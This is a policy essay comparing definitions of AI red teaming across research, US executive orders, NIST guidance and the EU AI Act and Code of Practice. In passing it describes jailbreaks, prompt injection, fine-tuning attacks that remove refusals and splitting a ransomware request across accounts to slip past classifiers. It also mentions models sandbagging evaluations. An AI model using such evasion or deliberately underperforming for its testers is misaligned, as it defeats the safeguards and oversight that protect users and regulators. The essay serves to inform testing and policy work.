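# What AI red teaming means: competing definitions and disputes over scope

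## Where the term came from and the activities it now covers

AI red teaming, in its most familiar form, means trying to make an artificial intelligence system misbehave in order to learn how it can go wrong. Companies that develop chatbots report doing it when they release new models, and governments have written it into their AI policies, but they do not all mean the same activity. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six published exercises, surveyed related research, and found no consensus on what the activity covers or how to judge its results. Some of the exercises used hand-picked specialists in fields such as national security, while others used crowdworkers with a time limit or language models that generated the attacks.

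The term "red team" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for its enemy. During the Cold War, the red team played the Soviet Union in simulations that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran for the US government. In the 1980s the National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security, where red teams imitated attackers to find weak points in classified systems. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, still defines a red team in this sense, as an authorised group that emulates an adversary's attack on an enterprise to show its defenders what works. For example, at the Council on Foreign Relations' launch of his book *Red Team*, Micah Zenko described government testers who tried to smuggle fake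 guns and explosives past screeners at six US airports and succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. The term later passed from computer security to AI. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that AI developers run red team exercises, which it defined as a "structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often by teams that take on an attacker's mindset. Executive Order 14110, the US order on AI of October 2023, uses nearly the same wording.

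The word "often" in that definition makes imitating an attacker typical of red teaming but not necessary. The term had already been loosening for some time. Cancian (2017), in *Red Team*, a review of Zenko's book, pointed out that Zenko applied the word to simulations, break-in tests and contrarian analysis generally, while most people in the field kept it for looking at a problem through an adversary's eyes. Majumdar and colleagues prefer the wide sense. They think a red team should question whether an organisation needs an AI system at all, long before there is anything to attack, and they regard the current focus on flaws in finished models as a narrowing of the idea. Critics of present usage therefore disagree about whether the term has widened or narrowed.

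### The parts of a test

Red teaming primarily tests a model, a computer program trained on data that turns an input, such as a typed question (a prompt), into an output. The public rarely uses a model on its own. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses "system" only for the combination of one or more models with other components, such as a chat window. The difference matters in practice because a bare model may do things that the finished system blocks, and the surrounding software may have flaws that no test of the model would reveal.

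Safeguards are measures meant to prevent harmful use of a model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, check the answers with classifiers (smaller programs that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable), monitor traffic and close the accounts of people who break the rules. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. It can be as simple as asking for forbidden instructions in the form of a scene from a play. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and those instructions divert the model from what its user asked. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection.

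A capability test measures how well a model can do a task under given conditions, for instance by counting how many of fifty programming problems it solves. A model that refuses to answer scores zero regardless of its ability, so testers who want to know the most a model can do rephrase the task, supply tools and allow many attempts. This is called capability elicitation.

A threat model describes who might attack or misuse a system, with what resources and for what purpose. For example, it might describe a teenager with a free account and an afternoon, or a government hacking unit with a year. A safeguard that stops the teenager may barely slow the hacking unit, so a report that safeguards "held" means little unless readers know which attackers the safeguards were tested against.

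Most of the public learns about these tests, if at all, from system cards, which developers publish with a model to report its testing and safeguards. OpenAI has used outside red teamers since the release of its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists system cards from GPT-4 to o1 that describe such work. Developers differ considerably in how much they disclose. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises in 2024, and the organisers of only three had published specific examples of the harmful behaviour they found.

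### Four readings and one chatbot

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that writes code and can search the web. It worries that a user might get the chatbot to write malicious software, such as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The company has trained the model to refuse these requests, a classifier screens the answers, and staff can suspend accounts. A manager now orders red teaming but doesn't specify who is on the team, which version of the model they get, or what counts as success. These questions all appear in the question bank that Feffer and colleagues drew up in 2024 for planning such exercises. Without answers to them, four groups of staff could each carry out the order in good faith and do quite different work.

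Security staff will take a request to red team an AI product as an order to imitate an attacker. For Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, emulating adversaries is "the defining feature of red-teaming". The testers are security professionals, either employees or hired, who work under written rules about what they may touch. They begin with a threat model, such as a criminal with a paid account, no inside help and three weeks. They attack the complete product with every safeguard switched on, because that is what the criminal would face. They aren't limited to persuading the chatbot, since real attackers go for the weakest point, as Sinha and colleagues stress. The testers might steal another customer's password, or split a request for ransomware into innocent-looking pieces and send them from several accounts. A finding consists of a complete route to the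 criminal's goal and whether anyone at the company noticed. If the testers fail, the company has learned something about an attacker with those resources, but rather less about one with more.

Published AI work seldom looks like this. Sinha and colleagues compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on cyber red teams. None of the AI papers reported the early stages of a security engagement, such as agreeing its terms or scanning the target, and none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. They conclude that the two communities should merge. Their opponents hold that AI and ordinary software differ in kind, and that rules borrowed from cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a rapidly changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers do not care about the difference. That answer is convincing for ransomware but weaker for harms with no attacker, such as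 a chatbot making a distressed user worse, where even they advise security teams to bring in psychologists.

Content policy staff are more likely to understand "red teaming" as looking for problems. In this sense, the tester provokes the system without having to play a particular adversary. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) starts from the older meaning, probing a system as an adversary would, and adds that the term increasingly covers provoking a model into undesired or simply incorrect answers. The definition in *STAR* (2024), a paper on red teaming language models, also includes harmful answers to harmless questions. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red teaming, describes the main aim of existing practice as getting a view of the whole "harm surface" of a model or system.

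For the chatbot, this means recruiting crowdworkers, invited experts or members of the public, as the organisers of a contest at the hacker conference DEF CON did in 2023. These testers use the ordinary chat window of a nearly finished version with its safeguards in place. Their instructions can be very loose. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found instructions that ranged from "make the AI behave badly" to a single named risk with its own list of subcategories. Under loose instructions, any output that someone judges harmful counts as a finding, whether it is ransomware, a slur or dangerous medical advice. This is the way to catch problems that nobody at the company had thought of, but it gives poor evidence about ransomware. Testers with limited time tend to look where harmful output is easy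 to get, and in one exercise in the 2024 survey some kept returning to the same risk area for that reason. If the final report contains no malware, the chatbot may have refused to write any, or the testers may not have asked for it.

A third group, responsible for the gravest risks, may want to know whether the model can write serious malware at all. Testing for this is called capability elicitation, and it is done by malware specialists together with engineers who know how to get the best out of this particular model. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating advanced AI, argues that the best way to elicit abilities can differ sharply from one model to the next, which gives a developer's own employees an advantage no outsider has. The testers should use a version without safeguards, since refusals would hide the ability they want to measure, so they have nothing to jailbreak.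 Feffer and colleagues found in 2024 that developers do sometimes give experts such versions. The finding is a level of performance, for example that the model produced working ransomware in 30 of 40 trials. A low score is also a finding, though it may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. A high score shows what a criminal could gain by getting past the safeguards or stealing the model, but the test gives no evidence about whether the safeguards would stop that criminal.

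It is debatable whether this third activity should be called red teaming, and usage in 2023 was divided. RAND published a study that year on AI and large-scale biological attacks with the subtitle "A Red-Team Approach", and the AI developer Anthropic described its work on severe threats under the title "Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety". *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out*, an Axios article from the same year, reported that OpenAI's new team for catastrophic risks would rely on red teaming and capability assessments, listing the two separately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, uses a broad definition, which *STAR* adopts. Under it, red teamers look for "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats", which includes measuring a model's abilities, collecting bad answers and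 breaking into systems.

Finally, a product team may take red teaming to mean testing a chatbot before it ships. This is the loosest reading, and it has plenty of support in practice. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked close to it. Those at outsourcing firms described themselves as stand-ins for hackers, but a risk management expert called the work "testing in advance" and compared it to content moderation. An employee of a large social media platform described a team of four who each monitored a set list of keywords. Some researchers use the term just as loosely. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies it to adversarial testing, jailbreaking and related approaches. Axios found in 2023 that the term had come to include any program that lets users try out prompts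 to see what goes wrong.

On this reading, the tester might be a product engineer, a contractor or an automated script, and the version tested is whichever one exists in the week before launch. Any failure counts as a finding, and so does a score. For example, the team might run a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule) of 500 requests for malware and report that the chatbot refused 490. That figure is useful for comparing this release with the previous one on the same requests. It is very weak evidence of how the chatbot would respond to a determined user, because nobody tried rewording the 490 requests it refused.

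"Evals", short for evaluations, is the usual word for tests of AI models, but its scope also varies. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), some organisations use it as an umbrella term that includes red teaming, while others use it only for benchmarks.

All four groups could finish in the same month with results that seem to conflict but are compatible. The unguarded model writes working ransomware, the hired attackers fail to get any from the finished product in three weeks, the crowd elicits insults but no malware, and the script records a 98 percent refusal rate. The company could truthfully describe any one of these results in its system card as the outcome of red teaming, because each fits someone's definition of the term.

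*What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, a 2023 article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains what this means for lawmakers. It criticizes equating red teaming with clever prompting. Some experts consider such prompting closer to stress-testing software than to a simulated attack, and it leaves out threats such as theft of the model itself. The article argues for a shared definition that covers security as well as safety, and describes red teaming as one phase of a broader testing process. If regulators use the term as a synonym for AI testing and never define it, they are likely to leave any requirement "wide open for interpretation". Under a law that simply told developers to red-team their models, the company in the example could run its 500 requests overnight and claim to have complied.

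## The definition in US Executive Order 14110 and what became of it

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, avoided one of the problems that CSET warned of by defining "AI red-teaming". President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies, and it can impose requirements on private companies only through powers that Congress has already granted. This order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industries that matter to national defence. The order was in force for less than fifteen months, but federal agencies used its definition for several different purposes in that time.

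### The wording of section 3(d)

Section 3(d) of the order defines AI red teaming as a "structured testing effort" meant to uncover flaws and weak points in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the help of the system's developers. Under the definition, dedicated red teams "that adopt adversarial methods" most often do this work, looking for flaws such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, and potential risks from misuse.

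Like the 2020 definition it echoes, the order qualifies the attacker's role with "often" or "most often", and it does the same for nearly everything else people associate with red teaming. Testers could attack a live product without telling its developer and still meet the definition. So could testers who belong to no red team and use no adversarial method. The definition requires only a structured testing effort to find flaws in an AI system, and the order does not define "structured" or "adversarial".

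The unqualified words in the definition exclude a few things. "Testing" rules out a review on paper, and with it the question Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to ask, which is whether an organisation needs an AI system at all. "Structured" presumably rules out a user who stumbles on a bad answer. The effort must also aim to find flaws, so demonstrating a model's strengths to customers would not count. "AI system" rules out very little, since section 3(e) extends it to any software, hardware or tool that operates "in whole or in part using AI".

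The list of flaws is even broader. The words "such as" leave it open, and "limitations" would cover almost any disappointing result, including a chatbot failing a school mathematics test.

Arguably, the definition's second sentence describes the normal case, so a sensible reader would take its adversarial methods as part of the meaning, and some readers did. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a paper from an event on the coming guidelines, paraphrased the order's definition as a structured testing effort "using adversarial methods". It left out "most often", which made the definition narrower than the one Biden signed. The paper also reports Professor Heidari's view that many people welcomed the order's mention of a specific method, but that it remained unclear exactly what a red-teaming exercise involves.

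Three common kinds of test show how broad the order's definition is. The first is a bias benchmark. For example, a company might give a model 2,000 pairs of job applications, identical except for the applicant's name, and use a script to count how often the model rates the two differently. This test is structured and looks for discriminatory outputs, which section 3(d) lists by name, so it qualifies even though nobody imitates an opponent or changes the questions in response to the answers. A high rate of unequal ratings is itself a flaw, so the objection that a benchmark only measures a rate and doesn't search for anything is weak here.

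In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into a computer system with its owner's permission. The definition easily covers a test of a chatbot's own website and software. It is less clear that it covers an attempt to steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, through the company's internal network. The flaw the specialists find may lie in an ordinary file server, and it is doubtful whether a file server that stores an AI model "operates using AI". The order also deals with the protection of weights in a separate reporting item. So the exercise closest to the older cybersecurity meaning of red teaming fits the definition less securely than the benchmark does.

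A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. They usually attack the product, so their methods are adversarial enough to fit the definition. It is unclear whether their work is a "structured testing effort", because the programme has rules and a price list, but the company doesn't decide who tests what and never hears about most failed attempts. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, writing before any guidance on the order had appeared, thought the definition "arguably" covered bug bounties, penetration tests and automated scanning.

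### Dangerous abilities reported as flaws

The order attached one duty for companies to the term, in section 4.2(a)(i)(C). It applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These companies had to tell the government how their models performed in "relevant AI red-team testing", based on guidance that NIST was to write. Until that guidance existed, they had to report the results of any red-team testing on four topics:

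- whether the model makes it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the development of exploits for them
- the use of software or tools "to influence real or virtual events"
- the possibility of self-replication or propagation

These are abilities, and calling them flaws stretches the word. Security companies would pay for a model that finds vulnerabilities in software. The biological and cyber topics fit section 3(d) only through the last item on its list, the potential risks of misuse. Self-replication fits awkwardly even there, because a model might copy itself to other computers without any human misusing it, so it would have to count as an "undesirable" behaviour. The topic of influencing events is worded so loosely that it could cover almost any AI agent that sends an email.

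Executive Order 14110 uses the word "performance" in two opposite senses. In section 3(k), which defines dual-use models, high performance is dangerous, since the tasks include helping non-experts build weapons. Section 4.2 requires companies to describe their safety measures, such as "mitigations to improve performance on these red-team tests", and there high performance means that the model behaved safely. A high score on a biological weapons test could therefore mean either, and a company reporting one would have to explain which it meant.

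Other parts of the order described AI testing without calling it red teaming. Section 4.1 told NIST to start work on benchmarks and guidance for "evaluating and auditing AI capabilities", especially in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and listed guidelines for red teaming as a separate task. It also told the Department of Energy to build evaluation tools for nuclear, chemical and biological threats, again without mentioning red teams. Only the reporting requirement called tests of dangerous abilities "red-team testing". Section 3(d) gave discriminatory outputs as an example of what red teams find, but section 10.1, on the government's own use of AI, listed red teaming and testing against discriminatory outputs as separate items.

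Under the last sentence of Section 3(k), a model counts as dual-use "even if" its developer gives it to users with technical safeguards that try to block the unsafe abilities. A red team's failure to get past those safeguards would have been a good result for the product but could not have taken the model out of the category. To do that, the company would have needed a different test, one showing that the model lacked the underlying abilities. In practice, neither test determined who had to report. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, the order based reporting on the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data.

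The reporting duty also did not require developers to test. During the interim period it covered "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a developer that had never tested whether its model could help bioterrorists had no results on that topic to report.

### The umbrella objection and the case for breadth

Geiger and Chopra noted that most traditional definitions of red teaming centre on emulating an attacker, while the order's definition is not limited to security or necessarily adversarial. They called it an "umbrella term for potentially many kinds of tests". Penetration tests, bug bounties, disclosure programmes and automated scans share a purpose with red teaming but use different methods, and Geiger and Chopra argued that none of them should replace the others. They also worried that the focus on red teaming would draw attention away from safeguards that involve no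 testing, such as incident response plans.

Geiger and Chopra nevertheless welcomed part of the definition's breadth, because the order recognised the value of looking for failures beyond traditional security. Geiger had been a judge at the 2023 DEF CON contest, where participants tried to get chatbots to produce abuse, harmful advice and wrong calculations, few of which would interest a traditional security team. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that includes Geiger, took the same position in its comments to NIST. It described testing as a key safeguard against poor security, discrimination, bias and inaccuracy, but insisted that testing should be only one component of a wider programme.

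Defining red teaming to include both security tests and other tests also makes it harder to justify legally protecting only one kind of tester. US law gives some protection to people who probe software for security holes in good faith, for example through an exemption from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Geiger and Chopra noted that it is unclear whether someone who probes a chatbot for racist answers has the same protection, and they wanted agencies to settle the point and fill any gap. The order did not address independent researchers, which they considered a glaring omission.

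Supporters of a broad definition can also appeal to history. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes the older military and cybersecurity practice as uncovering problems "in a plan, organization, or technical system", which covers much more than break-ins.

The best reason for the order's broad definition is that the order required companies to disclose their red-teaming results. A loose definition weakens a law that requires companies to red-team their models, as CSET warned, but it makes a disclosure law cover more of their tests. If the definition had required adversary emulation, a company could have withheld an alarming result on a biology benchmark because no one had emulated an adversary. Commerce had an interest in learning about that result, whatever the company called the test.

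This reason has limits, because results from very different tests are useful to a government only if it can tell the tests apart. Section 4.2 required companies to submit results and a description of their safety measures, but not a description of the testers' methods, time or access to the model, leaving NIST to fill that gap. Two companies could both have reported that red teaming found no serious help from their models with biological weapons, even if one had virologists test a model without safeguards for a month and the other spent an afternoon testing through the public chat window.

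### What the agencies did with the definition

NIST had 270 days to produce guidelines for red teaming. In its list of work under the order, NIST groups that task under one heading with guidance on evaluating capabilities and the provision of testing environments. The work listed there includes a draft on managing misuse risk, a software package called Dioptra for measuring how attacks degrade an AI system, and ARIA, a programme for studying AI in its social setting. No document listed under the heading has "red teaming" in its title.

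The fullest treatment in a finished document came from a companion task, which produced NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the agency's profile for generative AI, usually called AI 600-1. It lists red teaming under "structured public feedback", with focus groups, surveys and field tests. Its definition resembles the order's but does not mention red teams, adversarial methods or misuse. It also adds "inaccurate" to harmful and discriminatory in the list of bad outputs, so a chatbot's wrong answer about a train time would count as a finding. A page later, NIST gives a second description, in which the exercises identify adverse behaviour, work out how it could occur, and "stress test safeguards".

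The profile distinguishes four types of red teaming by who does it. Members of the general public bring their own experience and work best in large groups. Experts bring knowledge of a field such as medicine or cybersecurity. The third type combines the two, for instance by having experts check or modify prompts the public wrote. In the fourth, an AI model works alongside human testers, which can cost less and may turn up different harms. NIST doesn't ask any of these people to imitate a particular attacker. It says that the quality of the results depends on the team's background and expertise, and that organisations should analyse the results further before basing decisions on them. Elsewhere in the same appendix, it warns that jailbreaking tests may not systematically assess whether a system is valid or reliable, which means that successful jailbreaks don't measure how often the system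 goes wrong in normal use.

On 26 July 2024, NIST also published the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), which cites the order's instruction on red-teaming guidelines as part of its basis. Its scope is nearly the opposite of the profile's. The draft covers deliberate misuse, from weapons development to sexual images of children. It leaves out bias, discrimination and hallucination, although discriminatory outputs are among the first flaws listed in section 3(d) of the order. Practice 4.1 recommends measuring dangerous capabilities, and Practice 4.2 separately recommends using red teams to find out whether threat actors could get past the safeguards and misuse those capabilities.

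The NIST draft again defines red teaming in relation to an adversary. It says that before claiming an attacker probably cannot misuse a model, a developer should check that a red team with adequate resources cannot do so under realistic conditions. The developer should compare the team's expertise, time and money with the attacker's and account for any shortfall, perhaps by making the team's task easier. The team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. The draft also recommends stating how long the results are meant to hold, because new jailbreaks become public and may make a test out of date within months. NIST acknowledges that criminals may spend longer than testers can, and that some realistic tests, such as making a volatile substance, would be dangerous or unethical.

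The second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (January 2025) contains both meanings. Its glossary reproduces section 3(d) almost word for word, including discriminatory outputs. But Practice 4.2 is now titled "Red-team safeguards" and describes much narrower work than the glossary entry. Other tests that would fit the glossary's wording appear elsewhere in the document. Capability evaluation stays in Practice 4.1, where NIST advises testers to get the best performance they can by adjusting prompts, adding software tools or training the model further. Penetration tests and cybersecurity red teams appear under protecting the model from theft, and bounties under reporting by outsiders. This is roughly the separation that Geiger and Chopra had wanted and had expected NIST to supply in part.

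The separation was still incomplete. Practice 4.2 in the second draft also suggests testing the model without safeguards, which would show what the safeguards hold back but gives a red team nothing to bypass. NIST also relaxed some demands. In the first draft, it told developers to rely on outside experts with meaningful independence from the company, while in the second it made independence one of several qualities to consider. But the second draft has a better list of what a developer might document for each exercise, including its goal, the team's expertise, its resources, its level of access and the time it had. Those details would have distinguished the virologists' month of testing from the afternoon with the chat window, but the guidelines were voluntary and only in draft.

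The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used the term in yet another sense. It had sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, and that September it proposed to replace the survey with quarterly reports. The Federal Register notice, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), explains that the government must know about "potentially dangerous capabilities" that developers have identified. It lists the results of reliability tests and the results of red-team testing on the order's four interim topics as separate sources of this information. According to WorldECR's *Commerce proposes new rules to monitor advanced AI capabilities* (2024), the Bureau told the trade press that red-teaming efforts "involve testing for dangerous capabilities". NIST, also part of the Commerce Department, had published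 its first draft less than seven weeks earlier. That draft classed the same tests as capability measurement, a separate practice from red teaming.

The Bureau wanted to know whether the armed forces could rely on these models and whether foreign adversaries could turn them into weapons, which helps to explain the definition it chose. Whether a chatbot insults its users is not relevant to either question. A company above the thresholds would have had to report each quarter on its current activities and its plans for the next six months, then answer detailed follow-up questions within 30 days.

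The White House budget office handled the government's role as a customer for AI. Under the order, it had to work with the federal cybersecurity agency to advise agencies on external testing of AI, "including AI red-teaming for generative AI". Its guidance became memo M-24-10. According to Geiger and Chopra, the draft memo reflected the order's definition, so the broad sense of red teaming passed into the advice for federal agencies without the narrowing that NIST attempted elsewhere. This breadth matters more to a buyer than to a regulator, because an agency may have little to rely on beyond a vendor's assurance. The order also called for advice on independent evaluation of vendors' claims, but listed this separately from red teaming.

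### Revocation and the 2026 order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, five days after NIST released the second draft of AI 800-1. An order signed on 23 January, reproduced among the US Code notes at Counsel Stack, required senior officials to review all agency actions taken under the revoked one. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duty and the instruction that Commerce's proposed rule was meant to carry out. That rule had not become final by November 2024, when AGORA (2024), a database of AI policy documents, collected its copy. The budget office replaced M-24-10 with a new memo in April 2025.

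NIST's documents lasted longer, partly because they were never binding. NIST (2025) was still updating its call for comments on the AI 800-1 draft in February and kept it open until 15 March. The generative AI profile remained in use. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), a compliance tool dated 27 March 2026, matches the framework's security controls to the profile item by item, and some state laws borrow NIST's wording. A company that follows the profile today therefore uses a description of red teaming that dates from the Biden order but leaves out the adversarial methods.

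NIST also went on using the term in its research. Its report on the ARIA pilot, NIST (2025), describes model testing, red teaming and field testing as three types of testing. Red teaming is therefore one method among several, whereas the definition in section 3(d) is broad enough to cover many instances of all three. In that respect, NIST's usage is closer to what the order's critics had asked for.

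The next presidential order on testing advanced models, Executive Order 14409, does not contain the words "red team". Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register printed it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs several agencies to create "a classified benchmarking process" for assessing the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing.

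In The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*, Senator Mark Warner praised the proposal for testing before deployment and recalled praising the idea when the previous administration's order first advanced it. Both orders address what models can do, but Biden's required companies to hand over the results of their own tests on four topics, while Trump's has the government run the assessment, covers only cyber capabilities, and leaves participation to the developer. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contrasts this with a "top-down regulatory approach" under Biden.

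"Benchmarking" is a more accurate name than "red-teaming" for a process that has to place many models on one scale, since a threshold makes sense only if every model is given comparable tests. But a fixed test can understate what a determined attacker would get, as with the 500 malware requests in the chatbot example. The order leaves open how hard the testers should try, and outsiders cannot check because the process is classified. The result does not measure safeguards, since a model crosses the threshold on ability alone. The order doesn't treat that ability as a flaw, and it provides for giving trusted partners early access to covered models to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

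## How other laws and standards define adversarial testing

The European Union has required adversarial testing of the most advanced AI models since August 2025, though its AI Act does not define the term. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws covering many of the same models, but these do not prescribe any kind of test. Chinese standards are the most precise, setting the number of test questions, their topics and the pass marks. None of these texts defines red teaming, so developers have to work out their duties from other clauses about who does the testing, which version of the model the testers get, how hard they try and who reads the results.

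### The EU AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and mitigate systemic risks. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, with effects large enough to reach the EU market or society as a whole. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

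Because of the word "including", an evaluation without any adversarial testing falls short of Article 55. This makes the article stricter than Executive Order 14110, which described adversarial methods only as what red teams mostly used. Its stated aim also limits the duty to testing that bears on systemic risk. Crowdworkers' attempts to coax insults out of a chatbot may well be adversarial, but they don't count unless the insults bear on such a risk.

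There is some tension in Article 55 between "standardised protocols" and "adversarial testing". A protocol is useful because testers apply it in the same way to every model, whereas an adversary changes tactics after each refusal. A provider could resolve this by standardising the team's skills, hours and access and letting the testers choose their attacks. It could also run the same list of known jailbreaks each time, which costs less but is a much weaker test. Article 55 does not rule out this second approach, except perhaps through the phrase "state of the art".

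Among these provisions, only the EU AI Act's *Annex XI* mentions red teaming, in its list of the technical documentation that providers must keep. Providers of models with systemic risk must describe, "where applicable", their measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)". This wording makes red teaming one kind of adversarial testing. On that reading, the bias benchmark that qualified as red teaming under the US order would not qualify in the EU, because it has no adversarial element. The parenthetical example is a weak basis for a definition, but it is the best evidence in the Act.

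Annex XI is looser than Article 55 in other ways. It requires a description of the testing only "where applicable", which is odd because Article 55 obliges every such provider to do the testing. The description covers the arrangements for testing, but the results belong to a separate item on evaluation strategies. "Internal and/or external" means a company can use its own staff. The documentation goes to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, when it asks. Article 55 puts the information under the Act's confidentiality rules, so the public has no right to see it.

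Until a harmonised European standard exists, providers may rely on an approved code of practice to show that they comply. Those who follow neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Until then, the Commission had no power to ask whether a company's tests were adversarial enough, although the duty to test already applied.

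### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission published the code, which companies sign voluntarily, in July 2025. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the most detailed European rules on testing. The independent experts who led the drafting wrote in an accompanying statement that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the chapter.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a long glossary with entries for "model elicitation", "external validity" and "near miss", but none for red teaming or adversarial testing. According to one entry, the code uses "risk modelling" instead of the common "threat modelling" because the latter "has a specific meaning in cybersecurity". The same could be said of "red teaming", but the code keeps that term and uses it in two senses.

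The wider sense appears in Measure 3.2, on model evaluations. Its example methods include question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, "red-teaming and other methods of adversarial testing", and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. The measure therefore treats fixed question sets and red teaming as different methods of evaluation. Like Annex XI, it treats red teaming as a kind of adversarial testing. The list uses "and/or", so signatories can choose among the methods.

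They can't run only fixed tests, however, because Measure 3.2 also requires "open-ended testing of the model" to look for unexpected behaviour, the limits of the model's abilities and unplanned properties. This resembles the loose exploration that content policy staff call red teaming, though the code uses a different name.

The narrower sense appears in an appendix on security. Signatories must check their network defences and physical access controls through "frequent red-teaming as appropriate". Here red teaming means a simulated break-in at the company, the usual sense in cybersecurity. The appendix lists bug bounties and outside security reviews separately. A signatory may replace red teaming with another measure that achieves the same objective if it justifies the change to the AI Office.

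The security rules also contain the most concrete threat model in any of these laws and codes. Signatories must state which attackers their defences are meant to stop, and these must include "non-state external" threats. The glossary describes a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They start with major attack infrastructure but no access to the target. A red team hired to imitate them would know fairly well how much effort to make.

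The code has no comparable figures for people who misuse the model itself. Its elicitation rules require signatories to match the skills of the "misuse actors" in their own risk scenarios, so each company decides whether those actors are, for example, lone amateurs or well-funded laboratories. The company must submit its reasoning, so the AI Office can challenge the choice, but two honest signatories could still test for quite different lengths of time and both comply.

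#### What signatories must do to a model

Signatories must elicit a model's best performance before they conclude that it lacks a dangerous ability, by much the same methods as NIST's draft guidance on misuse suggests. They must also reduce the chance that the model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. The code sets out what the testing teams need:

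- access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safety measures
- members with relevant expertise, for example a PhD or three years of work in the field
- enough time, with at least 20 business days given as appropriate for most risks and methods
- enough computing power and engineering help to find software bugs or refusals that lower the scores

A separate rule requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. Fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains the model to remove its refusals, matter most for models that anyone can download. Signatories must test how well their safeguards work, and the required depth of testing depends on how much their case for release relies on them.

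A company that argues its model is too weak to help anyone build a biological weapon needs a thorough capability test, but a light test of its safeguards may be enough because its argument depends little on them. If a company concedes that its model could help and relies on refusals and monitoring to stop misuse, it needs a determined attack on those safeguards. This division is sensible and corresponds to the distinction NIST drew in its draft guidance on misuse between measuring dangerous capabilities and red-teaming safeguards. But it leaves a gap. Article 55 makes adversarial testing compulsory for every provider in the class, while a signatory that relies on its model's weakness could satisfy much of the code without anyone attacking the finished product. Elicitation by people imitating a misuser is arguably adversarial enough to fill the gap. The code's objectives state that following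 it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

The code requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of people. These are close to the four interim topics in Executive Order 14110, with self-replication now part of loss of control. Signatories must also consider other possible risks, including some to privacy and non-discrimination, but these count only if they are found to be systemic.

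#### Outside testers and the exemption for similar models

Besides running their own tests, signatories must normally bring in evaluators who have no financial or managerial dependence on them. If an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, finds nobody qualified, they may proceed without independent evaluators but must allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk.

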